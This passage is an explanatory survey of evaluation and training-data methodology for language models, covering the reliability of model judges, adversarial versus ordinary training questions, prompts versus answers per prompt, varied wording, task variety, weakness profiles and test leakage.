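Using few graders causes much the same problem as using few writers. Suppose one model judge scores every story in a test and is biased toward one model's style. The bias raises that model's score on every prompt, so adding more prompts won't average it out.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measures this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in final scores that reflects consistent differences between the systems under test. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance due to those differences, $\sigma_{sp}^2$ the variance because some systems do better on particular prompts, $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance because particular judges favour particular systems, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance. With $n_p$ prompts and $n_j$ judges, each scoring every answer once, the reliability is

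$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_j}}.$$

Adding prompts reduces every source of error except the judges' preferences, so with one judge, reliability cannot exceed $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2)$. If $\sigma_s^2$ is 3 and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is 2, the limit is 0.6 with one judge, 0.75 with two, and about 0.86 with four.

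Anand estimated these quantities from 350,000 judgments, mostly scores from 0 to 5. The systems were up to 14 models, each run with three sets of instructions. The prompts came from three well-known benchmarks and from a set that Anand chose because its prompts separated systems well. The next table shows the ceiling for a single judge and the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts, if each judge scores every answer three times. The panel of nine consists of the six current models plus a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate.

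| Prompts | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's selection | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

A single current judge can be good enough on some sets of prompts, but on MT-Bench one judge falls just short of 0.8, however many prompts it has.

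Changing the question put to judges can help more than adding judges. On matched MT-Bench material, replacing a general 0-to-5 scale with the benchmark's own instructions, its 1-to-10 scale and some reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. In a smaller test with 12 systems, Anand asked four judges which of two answers was better. The ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers using this method should therefore present every pair in both orders.

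A high reliability doesn't mean that the judges are right. If all of them prefer long, polished stories, the formula counts that shared preference as a real difference between systems, and adding similar judges won't expose the error. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a panel from one company probably provides fewer independent opinions than it has judges. The tester needs ratings from people to find out whether the judges share a preference that readers don't.

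## How prompt diversity affects training

A prompt that exposes a failure can also become training data, and developers usually want that data to be diverse. Papers use the word for at least four different things:

| What there is more of | Example |
|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | Three snail puzzles with different numbers and exceptions |
| Kinds of task | A snail puzzle, an interval function and a dragon story |
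| Wordings | One snail puzzle phrased in three ways |
| Answers per prompt | One snail puzzle with three different worked solutions |

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more prompts and more answers per prompt. For example, 12,000 training pairs could consist of 12,000 prompts with one answer each or 3,000 prompts with four. If a study adds prompts without removing anything, the model also gets more data, so we can't tell whether the variety or the amount caused any change in the results.

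### Do adversarial prompts make better training data?

Kaushik and colleagues tested whether questions written to fool a model were better for training than ordinary ones. They kept the number of questions fixed and varied how people wrote them. The 741 writers worked from the same pool of 10,000 short passages, and each was randomly assigned to try to fool BERT, to try to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model.

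They then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched passage by passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same writers had produced, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third came from the people who had worked without a model. The table averages the paper's results, given as the percentage of answers that were exactly right, on three adversarial test sets and on 12 varied sets from elsewhere.

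| Model trained | Tested on | Only questions that fooled BERT | Any questions by the same writers | Questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Adversarial sets | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT | Varied sets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | Varied sets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
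| RoBERTa | Varied sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that training on adversarial data usually improves a model's performance on other adversarial test sets and worsens it on varied ones. Judging by the averages, most of the harm seems to have come from discarding the questions BERT answered correctly. On the varied sets, RoBERTa lost 5.9 points when trained only on the questions BERT got wrong, but 1.3 points when trained on a random sample of the same writers' questions.

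Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. The questions that fooled BERT were also narrower. Among 1,130 held-out questions from each group, 50 of those that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 148 of those written without a model. BERT was probably good at dates, so questions about them rarely earned a bonus.

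Adding the new questions to existing data didn't remove the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the varied sets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered the average to 42.2%. Adding the random adversarial sample instead raised it to 47.0%, and adding the ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* reports more favourable results. Over 20 rounds, writers produced statements that either did or didn't follow from one of just ten passages. They wrote 550 statements per round under each of three arrangements: without a model, against a fixed model, and against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts wrote a separate test about the same passages without using a model.

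Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on examples written to fool it as it improved scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but they were more varied. In samples of equal size, they contained 25,600 different pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary examples.

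The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues never retrained the model that people wrote against, so their experiment resembles the early rounds of the 20-round study, in which ordinary data also did better. The 20-round study also trained on every example that passed its checks, including those the model got right. Most importantly, its main test covered the same passages as its training data. On two outside tests, all three arrangements left accuracy about where it was before the 20 rounds. Writing against an improving model seems to have covered a small area more thoroughly without making the model better elsewhere.

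Both experiments used small models from 2018 to 2020, which either picked an answer out of a passage or chose between two labels. No randomised study of this kind seems to exist for a current large language model.

### More problems or more solutions?

Developers can easily collect many long answers to the same prompt from current models. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether this can replace collecting more prompts. They trained small models on another model's worked solutions to maths problems. They kept the number of sampled solutions at about 64,000 and varied the number of problems, from 500 with 128 solutions each to about 16,000 with four each. They then discarded the solutions with wrong final answers.

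The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests:

| Model trained | 500 problems × 128 | 4,000 problems × 16 | 16,000 problems × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.0% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8% | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 29.0% | 28.8% |

Training on 16,000 problems instead of 500 made practically no difference. Yu and colleagues think this is because the models were mainly learning to work through a problem step by step, which they could learn just as well from 500 problems. Two of their other experiments support this. Training a model on problems it could already solve helped about as much as training it on a random selection. Training only on solutions with wrong final answers gave 97.7% of the accuracy achieved with correct solutions, probably because many of the wrong solutions contained just one mistake in otherwise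 sensible working.

This result is good evidence against collecting thousands more maths problems for this purpose, but it doesn't show that variety is unimportant. The 500 problems were a random sample from a large collection, so they were probably quite varied, and training on 500 snail puzzles might have worked much less well. All the problems came from one source and the main tests were in maths, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a model trained this way would write better stories.

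### When can extra answers replace extra prompts?

Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, give a formula for the choice between prompts and answers. A model's *loss* on an example measures how badly it predicts the answer, and training tries to lower the average loss. A small training set gives only a rough estimate of that average over all the prompts and answers the developer cares about. For a fixed model, the variance of the estimate is

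$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y|x}}{NK},$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $K$ the number of answers to each. $V_x$ measures how much the loss varies from prompt to prompt, and $V_{y|x}$ how much it varies between answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the variance between prompts and the variance between answers to the same prompt are both 1, and there are 1,000 prompts. The variance of the estimate is 0.002 with one answer per prompt and 0.00125 with four. Extra answers can't bring it below 0.001, because they reduce only the part that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The developer could reach 0.001 with 2,000 prompts and one answer each.

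If a prompt costs $C_p$ and an answer costs $C_r$, the best number of answers per prompt is

$$K^\star = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}.$$

Extra answers are therefore a good substitute when prompts are expensive, answers are cheap, and good answers to the same prompt differ a lot. Amin and colleagues estimated the variances for four datasets and measured how much the loss on unseen answers fell when they trained on two random answers per prompt instead of one:

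| Dataset | $V_{y\mid x}/V_x$ | Best number of answers if a prompt costs ten times as much | Fall in loss from a second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.102 | 3.3 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.136 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 1.1 | 1.8% |

The second answer helped most where the formula predicts. If prompts and answers cost the same, however, the formula's optimum is about one answer per prompt for all four datasets. The gains were also measured by adding answers without removing prompts, so they don't show that a second answer is better than a new prompt.

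If the total number of pairs is fixed and every pair costs the same, using fewer prompts never makes the estimate more precise, because the first term of the formula shrinks as $N$ grows and the second stays the same. Yu and colleagues found no benefit from more prompts, so either the first term was already tiny with 500 problems or something else limited their models. The formula describes only how precisely a dataset estimates the loss, and other factors also affect how good the trained model becomes.

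Amin and colleagues found that keeping only the highest-scoring answers made a model's output less varied than keeping a random selection. For the dragon story, a developer who keeps the four top-rated answers may end up with four versions of the flood rescue.

### New wordings of the same task

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) show the clearest benefit of varied wording in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained two models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, by showing them correct moves. In the standard training data, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the varied data, every example used four random words for the moves and explained which direction each word meant. The puzzles were of the same kind in both sets.

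The table shows the share of puzzles that the Qwen model solved:

| Training data | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Moves renamed as letters | Larger grid | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 98% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 19% |
| Varied wording | 91% | 89% | 92% | 53% | 9% |
| Standard wording, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| Varied wording, with reasoning | 100% | 98% | 97% | 74% | 40% |

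A model trained on the standard wording of a puzzle couldn't use new names for the moves. Lin and colleagues showed why with a test in which the prompt renamed the moves but the grader still accepted only the old names. The model solved 93% of these puzzles because it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training. After training on varied names, it solved none of them, because it followed the prompt and used the new names.

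With varied wording alone, scores on harder puzzles fell. Adding written reasoning to the training answers helped on the hardest puzzles, and combining it with varied wording did best overall. A card game gave a similar result. The model had to combine four cards in a calculation that makes 24, and the prompt gave the value of the picture cards. Varying that value during training raised success from 23% to 71% when the picture cards were worth 5, but only from 7% to 9% when they were worth 12. With a value of 12, the model has to follow the instruction and also do arithmetic with a number that never appeared in training.

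The evidence covers only two games and two models. The change also went beyond paraphrase, because the correct reply depended on the names in the prompt. When a developer rewrites "Which day does the snail reach the top?" as "When does the snail get out?", the answer stays the same, so the model has much less need to read carefully.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested an even smaller change, splitting the same text into different *tokens*. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads, and they are often whole words. A standard program normally chooses the split, but others are possible, such as "c" and "ar" for "car". They trained a small Llama model to treat unusual splits like the normal one. They then removed half, three quarters or seven eighths of the distinct prompts. In some runs, they also added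 new splits of the remaining prompts to keep the number of token sequences the same.

Splitting the same prompts into tokens in new ways did not make up for having fewer prompts. Models trained on fewer prompts handled unusual splits less well in safety tests, even when the number of token sequences stayed the same. Once few prompts remained, adding splits made the model less robust and worse at maths than training on the smaller set alone. This held when training compared the models' outputs. When training compared their internal activity instead, the number of prompts barely mattered.

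A paraphrase can still be useful if it comes with a new answer. Amin and colleagues compared several ways of training on a set of items with four paraphrases and four valid answers each:

| Training examples for each item | Loss on unseen answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, one answer | 1.691 |
| One wording, four different answers | 1.622 |
| Four wordings, each with a different answer | 1.616 |
| Four wordings, each with a similar answer | 1.630 |
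| Four wordings, four answers to each | 1.566 |

The second and third rows are nearly the same, so it didn't matter much whether the different answers came with one wording or four. The paper describes the similar answers as substantially weaker, but they produced about four fifths as much improvement as the different answers. Much of the benefit may come from having four training pairs instead of one.

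### New kinds of task

Training on several kinds of task might teach something that carries over to others. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on ten kinds of optimisation problem, such as planning the shortest route through a set of cities or packing the most valuable items into a knapsack. The training set had 15,000 examples. The researchers then tested the model on five outside benchmarks of logic, maths, science knowledge and instruction-following:

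| Training | Average on the five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.4 |
| Ten kinds of optimisation problem | 53.6 |
| Maths problems only | 53.9 |
| Both | 54.2 |
| Optimisation problems, copying another model's solutions | 38.4 |

The paper concludes that the variety of tasks matters more than the amount of data. Its table only weakly supports this, because training on maths alone did slightly better than training on ten kinds of optimisation problem. Maths is also closer to two of the five benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Training on both kinds of data scored only 0.3 points higher than training on maths alone, and the combined set was also larger.

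Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. Optimisation training raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 33.3% to 37.4%, a difference of eight questions.

In the last row, the same ten kinds of problem lowered the average by 12 points when the model learned by copying solutions. The training method made far more difference here than the number of tasks did in any of the paper's results. Adding tasks may still be worthwhile, but a developer should compare the result with training on the same number of examples from fewer tasks, using the same method.

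### From failures to new training prompts

A developer can also choose new prompts by looking at what the model gets wrong. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *EvalTree*. It starts with a benchmark and the model's result on each question:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires.
2. Software groups questions with similar skills, then groups those groups into larger ones. This produces a tree with broad skills near the top and narrow ones further down, and a language model names each branch.
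3. The method calculates the target model's accuracy on each branch and picks out those where it is reliably below a chosen level. Their names form a *weakness profile*.
4. A language model writes new training prompts and answers for each weakness in the profile.

The tree can reveal weaknesses that a broad category hides. A model might solve 75% of geometry problems but only 40% of those about the volume of solids, so training it on more prompts about geometry in general would mostly exercise skills it already has. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on prompts aimed at the weaknesses improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on prompts written for mathematical ability in general.

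The comparison tests which weaknesses the prompts should target, not how varied the prompts should be. The method can only find weaknesses that the benchmark covers. Its branches, like ProbeLLM's clusters, may also separate failures that share a cause, and training on new prompts for each branch may then fix none of those failures. Models asked to write many prompts tend to repeat a few kinds of exercise, so someone should read a sample of the prompts before training on them.

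### When test prompts leak into training

Once a developer trains on the prompts that exposed a failure, those prompts no longer measure how well the model handles new cases. If a share $c$ of a test has leaked and the model now answers all of those prompts correctly, a model with a true accuracy of $a$ will score

$$c + (1-c)\,a.$$

A model that can solve 60% of new problems will score 68% if a fifth of the test has leaked and it has memorised the answers. Leaked prompts also make models harder to tell apart, since all those that have memorised the answers will get them right.

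Near-copies cause a similar problem and are harder to detect. Suppose a developer finds that a model ignores the snail's exception, trains it on 100 similar puzzles and tests it on 20 more. A perfect score shows only that the model can now solve snail puzzles. To test whether it has learned to notice exceptions, the developer needs prompts that look different, such as the leaking tank or the interval function, and that have been kept out of training from the start.

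A weakness profile can leak information in the same way. If the developer builds the profile from a benchmark and writes training prompts to fit it, the same benchmark will probably overstate the improvement. The developer can reduce this risk by building the profile from one half of the questions and measuring the improvement on the other half.

Test results can influence a model even if no test prompt enters the training data. Lin and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest average score across their tests. This probably raised the scores a little, though it can't plausibly explain a rise from 0% to about 90%. Using a separate set of puzzles to choose the version would have removed the doubt.

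Information about a benchmark can also leak into training through the people who write the prompts. If a developer buys training prompts from the specialists who also write a benchmark, the model may learn their writing habits, as BERT apparently did in experiments by Geva and colleagues, even if no prompt appears in both sets. Searching the training data for copied text won't catch this. To prevent it, the developer has to know who wrote each prompt and assign each writer to either training or testing before anyone starts work.
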